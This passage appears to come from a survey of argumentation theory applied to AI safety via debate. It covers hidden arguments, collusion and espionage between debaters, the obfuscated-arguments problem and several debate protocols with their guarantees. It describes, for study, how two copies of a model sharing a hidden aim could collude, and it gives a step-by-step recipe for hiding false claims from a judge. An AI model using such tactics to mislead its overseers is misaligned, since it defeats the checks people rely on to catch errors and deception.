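The games in the previous section assume that both players know every argument. In most disputes, each side knows things the other does not and can choose whether to mention them. One group of researchers looks for rules under which nobody gains by hiding an argument. Another accepts that players will hide arguments and studies how hard it then is to play well or to cheat.

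### When hiding an argument pays

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a desired result. Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson first applied it to Dung's frameworks in 2008. Each agent holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. The judge then accepts the grounded set of the revealed arguments. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) studies agents who each want one particular argument accepted, called the agent's focal argument. It begins with agents who can hide arguments but not invent them, because someone checks that every argument has some evidence behind it.

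Their main example has four arguments in a row, each attacking the next. It can be retold with the patch:

- **h** (known to Alice): The engineer was on leave that day.
- **g** (the engineer's statement): I edited the tests myself, not the agent.
- **b** (Bob's argument): The agent edited the tests, so their passing shows little.
- **a** (Alice's focal argument): The patch is safe, because all the tests pass.

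If everyone reveals all their arguments, *h* defeats *g*, so *b* stands and defeats *a*. If Alice withholds *h*, nothing attacks *g*, so *g* defeats *b* and *a* stands. Alice does better by withholding *h* because *h* discredits the only witness who protects her case.

Full disclosure is always an agent's best choice exactly when hiding arguments can never make a focal argument succeed that would fail under full disclosure. That condition is hard to check, so Rahwan and colleagues give a simpler test. One argument indirectly defeats another if a chain with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second. If no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal argument, every agent does best by revealing everything, whatever the others do. Alice fails this test because a chain of three attacks leads from *h* to *a*.

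To prove this, suppose the judge currently accepts *a* and Alice reveals one more argument. The new argument can remove *a* from the grounded set only if an odd chain of attacks leads from it to *a*. Without such a chain, revealing another argument may help her and cannot hurt her. The test is stricter than necessary, though. If Alice also held an unanswerable reply to *b*, she would gain nothing by hiding *h*, because the judge would accept *a* either way.

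The test also applies to the ban on attacking one's own arguments, although Rahwan and colleagues do not discuss that rule. When every attack goes from one debater to the other, a chain with an odd number of attacks that starts from one of Alice's arguments must end at one of Bob's. Neither debater can then hold an argument that indirectly defeats their own case, so both should reveal everything. This reasoning does not hold for the engineer's statement, because it belongs to neither side. It also fails when a debater's own arguments contradict each other, since the ban only stops her from presenting both and she can still choose which one to hide.

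If agents can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues need a second condition to guarantee honesty: no argument that an agent lacks may directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. A debate in natural language will rarely meet this condition, because most objections have some reply that would defeat them if it were true, and a debater can make up such a reply unless the judge checks the evidence.

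### Choosing a move with private arguments

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) starts from a murder case. Investigators have found a suspect's identity card near the scene, and he says that someone stole it. When they claim that only he was near the scene, he says he was at a certain facility at the time. They reply that nobody can enter that facility without an identity card, so nobody can have stolen his. His second defence let them refute his first, because they could not have made this reply until he mentioned the facility.

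Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, models such disputes as a game on Dung's frameworks. Each player has a private stock of arguments, and both can see a common pool. The proponent wants the judge to accept a particular argument, and the opponent wants to prevent this. They take turns adding one or more arguments to the pool and cannot take any back. A player who cannot achieve their aim on their turn loses.

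A debater can lose by always saying as much as possible or by always saying as little as possible. Suppose Alice can argue that the patch is safe by citing either the passing tests or a successful trial on a live server. Bob knows that any trial on that server would have damaged customer records, but not that one took place. Alice wins if she mentions only the tests, but loses if she also mentions the trial, because Bob can then argue that it damaged the records. In another case, Bob's objection relies on a premise that Alice can challenge, and she loses if she doesn't challenge it. Governatori and colleagues give both cases in symbols.

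At each turn, a player must decide whether some selection from their private stock of arguments would achieve the desired result. This problem is NP-complete even under grounded semantics. It is in NP because a player who guesses a good selection can check it by computing the grounded set. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) proves that it is NP-hard by translating the satisfiability problem into a choice of move. The proof uses defeasible logic and can be illustrated with the formula (v ∨ w) ∧ (¬v ∨ ¬w).

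1. Alice's private stock consists of four bare claims: v, ¬v, w and ¬w.
2. The pool contains rules under which v or w establishes the first clause, and ¬v or ¬w establishes the second.
3. A further rule establishes Alice's conclusion once both clauses are established.

If Alice plays v and ¬w, she establishes both clauses and her conclusion. If she plays all four claims, each one is contradicted by its own negation, so she establishes nothing. In general, she has a winning move exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

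In the earlier example of 50 events with two contradictory records each, a judge who used credulous acceptance had to search through about 10¹⁵ combinations. Grounded semantics spares the judge this search, but Alice now has to do it. If she presents both records of an event, the judge accepts neither, so she has to pick one record for each event before she speaks. A debater with limited computing power may therefore lose even though a winning selection exists, and the judge can't tell whether she failed to find it or had no good case. If she finds a winning selection, the judge can check it quickly.

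### Collusion and leaked arguments

Maher was thinking of lawyers, who may betray their clients or spy on the other side. In collusion, the two players agree in advance who will win and then arrange a game that looks genuine. In espionage, one player secretly learns all the other's arguments and looks for a strategy that wins no matter what the other does.

Maher calls the game resistant to one of these forms of cheating if cheating that way belongs to a higher complexity class than playing honestly. This assumes that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. The idea comes from research on voting, where Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that people may not manipulate an election if it is too hard to work out how.

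Espionage is PSPACE-complete under grounded and stable semantics for every aim Maher considers, so the game is resistant to it. Resistance to collusion depends on the semantics and the proponent's aim. In the table, Σ₃ is the class of questions with three alternating quantifiers, starting with "there is". "NP with counting" extends NP by letting an algorithm check whether more than half of all cases meet a condition, and is at least as hard as the whole polynomial hierarchy.

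| Where the proponent wants her argument | Proponent's move | Opponent's move | Arranging for the proponent to win | Resistant to collusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the grounded set | NP | NP | Σ₂ | yes |
| In at least one stable set | NP | Σ₂ | Σ₃ | yes |
| In every stable set | Σ₂ | NP | Σ₂ | no |
| In more than half of the stable sets | NP with counting | NP with counting | one level higher | yes |

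The second row follows the 2021 survey by Governatori and colleagues. Maher's 2016 paper placed that problem in Σ₂ and did not count the aim as resistant. The survey's higher class makes sense because the colluders must leave the opponent with no move at the end, which means checking that for every selection he could still play, some stable set contains the proponent's argument. When she needs her argument in every stable set, the colluders' plan has only the form "there is a sequence of moves such that for every …", so it is no harder to find than an honest move of hers.

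"Resistant" describes the worst case as disputes grow, and it offers little protection in small ones. If each player has ten private arguments, only 2²⁰ (about a million) pools are possible. The legal moves depend only on the pool and on whose turn it is, so under grounded semantics a computer could examine every position and solve both the collusion and espionage problems. Governatori and colleagues accept that worst-case complexity may not reflect how hard these problems are in practice, and they call for experiments. They also leave open what happens when a player learns only some of the opponent's arguments, which they think may be more realistic. In that case, a spy who learns of a single damaging argument can avoid provoking it without solving a PSPACE-complete problem.

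### Losing on purpose

In *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, Maher (2020) found collusion that the 2016 model did not detect. The patch example can show how it works. Alice has *a* and the diff (*c*). Bob has the edited tests (*b*) and the log (*d*), and he also knows that the log was faulty that day. In a normal game under grounded semantics, they take turns playing *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Alice cannot answer the log, so Bob wins.

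If Alice and Bob have agreed that she should win, Bob can play *b* and mention in the same turn that the log was faulty. Alice replies with *c*, and *d* is useless to Bob because he has already discredited it. His defeat looks genuine because he has obeyed the only rule in the 2016 model, which was that a player who can move has to move.

Maher's remedy is to require minimal moves, so a player may not play a set of arguments if part of it would have been enough. Since *b* alone was enough, Bob's remark about the log breaks the rule. Maher proved that the rule does not disadvantage an honest player, because playing a superfluous argument now is never better than saving it for later. The rule also makes collusion harder to plan. When the proponent needs her argument in every stable set, the colluders have to check that for every smaller selection she could have played, there is a stable set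 without her argument. This check adds a quantifier, which raises their problem from Σ₂ to Σ₃. When both players must follow the rule, every aim that Maher considers under grounded and stable semantics is resistant to collusion.

Some collusion still looks exactly like honest play. Suppose Bob's objection relies on both the diff and the log, so Alice can answer it by discrediting either one. He has a second objection in reserve, which she can answer only by citing the log. If she discredits the log now, she will lose when he raises the second objection. An honest Alice may do this because she does not know what Bob has in reserve, while a colluding Alice does it deliberately. No rule can forbid the choice, because it would have been the right one if Bob's second objection had been different. Maher concludes that no set of fair rules can expose all collusion.

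Maher's players are also supposed to serve their clients, which is different from helping the judge find the truth. In the game with the faulty log, the judge would find the patch safe if both players disclosed everything they knew. When both players are loyal to their clients, Bob hides what he knows about the log and wins, so the judge reaches the opposite verdict. If he colludes with Alice, the judge finds the patch safe. Making a debate resistant to collusion therefore helps keep the debaters competing but does not guarantee a better verdict.

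### Two copies of one model

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters to make them equally strong. Applying the theory above to such a pair is an inference. The first assumption to weaken is that debaters have private arguments, because two copies have the same knowledge and can in principle find the same arguments, although chance may lead them to different ones in a given debate. In the earlier example, a second copy arguing for Bob would probably also know that the engineer was on leave, and would mention it because it protects *b*.

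When both debaters know every argument and have room to present all of them, hiding arguments achieves nothing. The debater who would win under full disclosure can reveal everything, and the other can't undo that disclosure. Kovařík and Carey (2019) prove a similar result in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* for a simple model in which each statement truthfully reveals one fact. If the answer depends on at most N facts and each debater can make N statements, optimal play leads to the true answer.

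One more relevant fact is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose a patch is safe only if it passes four checks. It had an even chance of passing each one, and it passed them all. Each debater may make three statements. Alice reports three passes, and Bob uses his statements on something else. The judge is left with a 50% probability that the patch is safe, although the debaters' six statements could have covered all four checks. With ten checks, the probability would be 1 in 128.

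The judge in this model ignores that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who considered this and knew that Bob had seen all the results could infer from his silence that the remaining checks had gone well, but that inference is sound only if Bob wants to win.

A zero-sum reward gives him a reason to want that, and it means no agreement about a single debate can benefit both debaters. Maher's colluders need an incentive from outside the game, such as a bribe. A model in training receives no bribes, but it might acquire an aim other than winning, such as getting a particular patch installed. Two copies of the model would then share that aim, and each could work out the same plan without communicating. Each copy can also predict what the other knows, so what Maher calls espionage would be their normal situation.

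Kovařík and Carey list collusion and the selective use of evidence among the ways debate could fail. They mention, as one remedy, a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that that second debate may be harder to judge than the original question.

Even without collusion, a zero-sum score may not give a debater a reason to refute errors. Buhl and colleagues hope that training will bring the debaters close to an equilibrium in which both are honest. Lechner and colleagues show that this depends on what each debater minimises. In their model, a proposer gives an answer, a responder tries to refute it, and neither knows in advance how the judge decides. If the responder minimises its worst-case loss, all its strategies are equally good, because in the worst case the proposer is right in every round and cannot be refuted.

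They give an example in which one question, with two possible answers and two supporting arguments, is asked T times. One argument makes the judge give the right answer regardless of the responder. With the other, the judge believes whatever the responder says. A responder that always agrees with the proposer meets the worst-case standard, but with probability 1/4 the proposer starts with both the wrong answer and the wrong argument, and nobody ever corrects it. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4. Scoring the responder by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided, fixes this. The responder then has to refute whatever it can, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

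Minimising regret does not always solve the problem. In another example by Lechner and colleagues, the right answers are easy to learn, but the proposer can win only by guessing a new supporting argument for each question. Opponents who minimise regret can still be wrong in half the rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) also recommends cooperation, and proposes rewarding each debater for how much its statements reduce uncertainty about the right answer. A trainer could measure this directly only on questions whose answers are known.

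Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but they were wary of it because debate relies on each side pointing out the other's flaws. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained a model to debate copies of itself, offers some evidence for their view. It suggests that hearing both sides during training discouraged the debaters from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The cooperating debaters of Lechner and colleagues learn faster because they are defined as wanting the right answer. If two copies of a model shared some other aim, a cooperative reward would leave neither with a reason to object.

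## What happens when a flawed argument cannot be refuted in time?

An honest debater who is trying to win can still fail to refute a false argument, because finding the flaw may take more computation than anyone has. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They found it while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could tell which steps were false.

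### One false claim among many

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption relies on this. Alice splits the numbers below x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob has to pick an interval to dispute. Alice then splits that interval, and they continue until the judge can test a single number by division.

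Bob is very unlikely to find the factor by guessing. Suppose x has 617 digits, a common size for an RSA key, and Alice covers only the numbers from 2 to its square root, which must include a prime factor if x isn't prime. In each round, at most one interval contains the factor. If Alice makes ten intervals each round, the debate takes about 308 rounds, and his chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. The prime-counting debate avoided this problem only by giving Bob unlimited computing power.

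In Dung's theory, Alice's argument would fail immediately, because some true statement of the form "this number divides x" attacks one of her claims about the intervals and has no attackers itself. The graph contains that statement whether or not anyone has thought of it, but in a debate Bob can use it only if he knows which number to name.

Bob has a good objection, which is that the Miller–Rabin test shows that at least one of the claims is false. He is in the same position as Mary, who knew that her colleague could not afford both conferences but not which one he would miss. The rules of a recursive debate don't let him raise this objection, because he has to choose one interval.

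Changing the rules to let a debater claim that an argument contains a mistake he cannot locate would not be enough, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an honest debater argues that x is not prime and supports this with a long proof that the primality test is reliable. His dishonest opponent replies that the proof has a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who cannot say which step is wrong. If the judge checks a step at random, it will always be correct in the sound argument and almost always correct in the flawed one.

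Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell these two cases apart. A mistake in a short proof should be much easier to find than a factor of x, so the failure to find one is better evidence. Their physics debates were harder to tell apart. They give a recipe for the dishonest side:

1. Pick a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
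2. Argue that the claim is true and that it implies your answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

In the end, either the disputed claim happens to be true, or the debater has collected many false assumptions from which almost anything can be argued. Honest arguments can look much like flawed ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was expanded. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find any flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are false.

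### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. One debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that one. If the computation has T steps, the honest debater needs time on the order of T log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because every step is written out. The theorem assumes that both debaters can accurately predict what a person would say about any step.

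People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol works with probabilities. Alice might say that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes the figure, the judge polls a sample of raters. Small errors in such figures can add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that if every figure is off by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × ε. The number of judgments grows with K². An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this requirement, but whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because changing a single answer reverses the result.

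The drawback of this protocol is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the protocol and its limits, points out that an AI system may quickly solve a problem with rules of thumb that would take enormously long to justify to a person. Suppose Alice's solution has a million steps that make sense to an AI system, and each would take another million steps to justify to a human judge. The full argument would have 10¹² steps. With one level of recursion, Alice would write out her million steps, Bob would dispute one, and she would expand only that one, for a total of two million. But Bob would have to know which step is false, so obfuscation would work again.

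The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem she claims to have solved. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the factors of the product. He knows the answer, so he would catch a lie. If the copy admitted that it didn't know, Alice would have trouble explaining how she knew about x. This works only if Bob can produce problems that look just like the disputed ones and whose answers he knows. The post describes puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions for which this is infeasible.

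### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice gives an answer and divides it into subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to all the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces Bob's estimates.

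Alice's reward in each round depends on the difference between Bob's earlier probability for the current claim and the one his new estimates imply. She gains an amount proportional to the difference if she predicted its direction correctly, and loses that amount otherwise.

If Alice divides the factoring problem into 100 intervals, Bob can say that exactly one of her 100 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives her conclusion no chance of being true, but each separate claim a 99% chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will almost certainly choose a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be only one percentage point too low. If she divides that interval into 100 more, his next estimates will be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

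If x really is prime, an honest Alice can make the same argument about intervals, and Bob can give the same estimates, each again wrong by only one point. The rules can't reward this argument without also rewarding the obfuscated one, so Alice has to find a less fragile argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls a step ρ-stable if, for every ε, subclaim answers that each have at most a probability ε of being wrong lead to a conclusion that has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. When 100 claims all have to be true, ρ is 100. The July 2026 version of the paper corrected a mistake in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

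Under the corrected theorem, if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and all her steps are ρ-stable, her expected reward over d rounds is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly as often as she can.

These guarantees are weaker than those of the 2024 protocol. They hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be misled on a particular one. They also apply to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training. Bob also needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 8 to the power q, where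 q is the number of subclaims in a step. This term is 512 for three subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99.

The conditions on Alice are also strict. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, the equilibrium theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions only if each condition on Alice's arguments fails on at most about one question in 25,600.

### Two moves for the critic

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol with simpler rules and stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Alice states an answer, divides the problem into q subclaims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand on a rule that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the original claim, such as a majority vote. Bob then has two possible moves:

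- He can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses immediately.
- Otherwise, he picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that one.

After d rounds, the judge rules on the single subclaim that remains.

Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a mistake, without knowing beforehand where the mistakes are. If Alice instead names 50 papers, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to rule that out.

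Fractional block sensitivity, the ρ in the definition of stability, extends this calculation to any rule. A set of subclaims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Each subclaim gets a nonnegative weight, and the weights in every critical set must add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. When Alice counts 66 papers, every critical set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 for each is enough, and ρ = 66/17, or about 4. When she counts 50, each of them is a critical set on its own and needs a weight of 1, so ρ = 50.

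Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in the next round, where Alice has to defend the false answer he picked. After d rounds, the judge sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, unless Alice has already lost.

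With 99 subclaims in each step, three rounds and ρ = 4, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. About 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability, even though the complete tree has 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims.

| | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Sensitivity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice writes | The whole argument | One step per round | One step per round |
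| What Bob has to do | Find a false step | Estimate probabilities | Test for fragility, then pick at random |
| Where the guarantee holds | On every question | On average over questions | On every question |
| Status of honest play | Wins against any opponent | Stackelberg equilibrium | Dominant strategy |

A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the other player does. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can answer all the subclaims and no step exceeds the agreed limit on ρ. If her answer is false, Bob wins with overwhelming probability once they have repeated the debate on the order of ρᵈ log n times, where n is the length of the question. "Worst case" here means that the guarantee applies to each question separately.

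### No protocol can do better without more information

Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They treat human judgment as a black box, which a protocol can query but not inspect. Suppose every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions are different. Then any protocol that is right with probability at least 1 − ε must ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ of those questions. This count includes the questions Bob answers himself by predicting what a person would say.

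The proof relies on the fact that, however a checker chooses its m questions, there is a critical set of final questions that it has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of touching. Reversing the answers to that set reverses the conclusion, but a checker that asks none of those questions cannot detect the change. For three rounds and an error rate of 5%, a checker therefore needs at least 58 questions for an argument with ρ = 4 and 112,500 for one with ρ = 50. This bound applies to each argument separately, so choosing questions differently cannot reduce the number needed for the second argument below 112,500.

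A better protocol would have to use something that the black-box model leaves out. Classical interactive proofs, in which a single powerful prover convinces a weak verifier, achieve more by using the code of the procedure that checks the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems about such proofs are false when the procedure consults a black box, and nobody has the code for human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives one-prover proofs for computations that do consult human judgment. The method needs either a result that survives errors in a small fraction of the judgments, or judgments with a simple algebraic structure. The first condition is again a form of robustness, which implies a low ρ by Li and colleagues' calculation. A protocol might also let Bob exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, a possibility that Li and colleagues leave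 open.

### Fragility as an undercutter

Bob's two moves resemble undercutting and undermining, though Li and colleagues do not use these terms. When he shows that a step is too sensitive, he denies that the subclaims are a good enough reason for the conclusion, but he does not deny the subclaims or the conclusion. When he picks a subclaim, he disputes a premise, though he may have no reason to think that this particular premise is false. In this he is like Socrates in the discussion game, who asks questions without asserting anything. Bob has no move that corresponds to rebuttal, since he never argues for the opposite answer.

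In Dung's theory, Alice could reinstate her argument by attacking an undercutter, but she can't do that here because ρ is calculated. Her only remedy is to find a sturdier argument before the debate starts. A successful undercutter also normally leaves the conclusion undecided, whereas here it makes Alice lose the debate. A developer should therefore conclude from such a loss only that Alice had no adequate argument, and not treat it as evidence that her answer is false.

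The undercutters common in the literature on defeasible reasoning are about exceptions, such as the agent having edited the tests. Li and colleagues' definitions have no separate move for these. They require that correct answers to the subclaims settle the original claim, and that a person can easily see this. "The tests pass, so the patch is safe" does not meet this requirement, so Alice would have to rule out the exceptions with further subclaims: the agent did not change what the tests check, the test program works, the tests cover the relevant code, and so on. This is McCarthy's qualification problem, in which someone can always think of another condition that the rowboat must meet. Each condition adds 1 to ρ because all of them have to hold.

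### Which sound arguments are too fragile?

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ |
|---|---|
| One true subclaim is enough, as when either the tests or a review would establish safety | 1 |
| Majority of 99, and Alice says that all 99 agree | 99/50, or about 2 |
| Majority of 99, and Alice says that 66 agree | 66/17, or about 4 |
| Majority of 99, and Alice says that 50 agree | 50 |
| All n subclaims must be true | n |

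An argument with a single premise also has ρ = 1, even if the premise is doubtful, because Bob knows exactly where to look. A high ρ means a single error could be in any of many places.

The limit on ρ does not rule out every argument with many conditions. Alice can group 64 conditions into four sets of sixteen, divide each set into four sets of four, and then divide those into single conditions. Every step has ρ = 4, and the debate takes three rounds. A false condition is as hard to find as before, since Bob reaches it in one debate out of 64. A protocol therefore has a limit on ρᵈ, here 4³ = 64, and Alice can stay within it by using a few steps with many conditions or many steps with few.

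Long mathematical proofs exceed any practical budget, because one false step can ruin them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a computer check the mathematical parts and using debate only for the rest. The hope is that every important claim either has a proof that a computer can check or depends on many pieces of noisy evidence, none decisive on its own.

Li and colleagues' measure also treats arguments for close decisions as fragile, because it depends only on how the subclaims combine and ignores how certain each of them is. An election that ends 50 to 49 has a clear winner if the count is reliable, but by this measure the argument for that winner is as fragile as the one about 50 papers. This strictness is easier to defend when the subclaims are uncertain. If each of Alice's 50 papers has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least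 one is wrong is 92%. Mistakes about the other 49 papers might cancel it out, but a majority of one is still too small to rely on. With 66 papers, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most about 19%, even if the mistakes are not independent.

Claims that something is absent worry me more, because overseers often need them. "This patch contains no hidden back door" is true only if every part of the patch is harmless, just as x is prime only if no interval contains a factor. "This patch contains a back door" needs only one example and has ρ = 1. The protocol therefore makes it much easier to defend the claim that a patch has a back door than the claim that it has none. Alice could try to make her argument sturdier, for example by getting many independent reviews of the whole patch and relying on the majority. But the judge would have to agree that a majority of reviews settles the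 question, and the reviewers could all miss a well-hidden back door.

Barnes and Christiano expected many important decisions to lack arguments small enough or robust enough to verify. The later theorems make this worry precise but don't settle it, because the answer depends on how often robust arguments exist for the questions people want to ask.

### Can debaters learn to play this way?

An honest strategy is useful only if training can find it. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues defined a "debate learning dimension" for debaters who cooperate and learn from verdicts alone. It is the number of mistakes an adversary can force by choosing every question and verdict, as long as at least one possible judge could have given all the verdicts so far. The best deterministic learner makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case. The count has to include past rounds because debaters who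 never see the true answers may not know which of their earlier answers were mistakes.

A simple example shows why errors by the judge are so damaging. The true answer is either yes to every question or no to every question. Four short debates are possible on each question, and one of them leads the judge to the wrong verdict, but nobody knows which. A debate picked at random produces the right verdict three times in four. Lechner and colleagues prove that a randomised learner can keep its expected number of mistakes below nine, however long training lasts. Suppose instead that in a random third of the rounds the judge gives the wrong verdict whatever the debaters say. The verdict is then right in 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the rounds, so it carries no information, and the debaters can do no better than guess for as long as this continues.

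In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after every round, k wrong answers add little more than k mistakes. For debaters, the number of added mistakes can grow with d × k, where d is the dimension. But Lechner and colleagues give a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters that makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average.

Judging errors also affect the sensitivity-based protocol, although the following calculation is an inference from its rules. Li and colleagues assume that the final judgment is always correct. If the judge instead wrongly rejected a true final claim in 1% of debates, an honest Alice who had to win all 190 debates in the earlier example would fail about 85% of the time. The developer would have to assess her by how often she loses, which is about 1% of the time if she is honest but can be as little as 2.5% if she is not. Telling these rates apart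 reliably takes several hundred debates. If the judge makes the same mistake every time a certain kind of claim comes up, running more debates doesn't help.

### What a safety case still needs

Buhl and colleagues list a solution to obfuscated arguments among the key assumptions of their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular use. They compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that expands every branch of an argument and has a simulated human judge rule on each. M would take far too much computation to run, so their case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. They identify obfuscation as the main way this could fail. The case also needs evidence that small errors would not change M's answers. They did not know how to provide this evidence and left that part of their diagram blank.

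Li and colleagues' theorems are a large step towards the proof, but they provide no evidence that the arguments used in AI research are robust. Buhl and colleagues point out that a lack of robustness would make debate less useful but not necessarily unsafe, since a question without a stable argument would get no answer. That is reassuring only if developers accept getting no answer, and a company that got no verdict on most of its agent's work would be under pressure to use the work anyway.

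Two other problems would remain even if most arguments were robust. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiments will work, comes from seeing many examples and may be hard to break into subclaims. Alice can then be right but have no argument to present. A false claim can also get through because a word changes its meaning. Alice could use "safe" to mean "passes the tests" in one subclaim and "does no harm" in another, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is cross-examination, in which Bob asks a saved copy of Alice what she meant. The copy does not know which subclaim the debate went on to examine. The published rules of prover-estimator debate and of the sensitivity-based protocol do not include cross-examination.

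## When is it safe to stop a debate?

A judge has to stop listening at some point, but a verdict on defeasible arguments holds only for the arguments heard so far. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) contrasts the games that logicians use as proofs, where players draw on a fixed body of information, with real disputes, where they add information as they go. That new information can always overturn the outcome, so the judge needs a way to tell whether anything still unsaid could change the verdict.

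### How little it takes to change a verdict

Suppose several arguments attack *a*, and the judge rejects it. Alice then adds one argument, *z*, that attacks all of them and has no attackers. The first application of F adds *z*, and the second adds *a*, because *z* attacks every attacker of *a*. One such addition can get any argument accepted unless that argument attacks itself. Conversely, one unattacked objection is enough to defeat *a*.

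*Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (Baumann and Brewka, 2010) studies the general problem of changing a framework to make a chosen set of arguments acceptable, which is called enforcement. It proves that for any conflict-free set E, adding a single new argument can make E part of an accepted set under complete, grounded, preferred and stable semantics. The new argument attacks everything outside E, and nothing attacks it. Since E is conflict-free, all its attackers are outside it, so the new argument defeats them. E and the new argument then form the only accepted set.

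In the example of the diff and the log, no preferred set contains both *a* (the patch is safe) and *d* (the log shows that the edit did more than correct a typo), even though *a* and *d* do not attack each other. Suppose Alice finds a specification showing that the old expected result in the test was wrong. The edit then did more than correct a typo, but it also improved the tests. Her new argument attacks both *b* and *c*, so the judge now accepts both *a* and *d*.

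*Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) describes how to measure the effort by counting the attacks that someone has to add. Suppose *a* faces two objections, Alice has a reply that defeats both, and the reply faces an unanswered objection. Alice could defend *a* by adding an attack on each of the two objections, but a single attack on the objection to her reply also works. In general, to get *a* into a preferred set, one counts, for each conflict-free set that contains *a*, the attackers that the set does not attack back. The smallest count is the number of attacks needed. This number does not measure how hard the attacks are to find, which was Bob's difficulty in the factoring example.

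New arguments cannot make a judge accept two arguments that attack each other. If the new arguments don't attack any existing ones, every existing argument keeps its status under grounded and preferred semantics. But a judge can reverse a verdict without any new argument by changing the semantics, which Baumann and colleagues compare to applying civil instead of criminal standards of proof.

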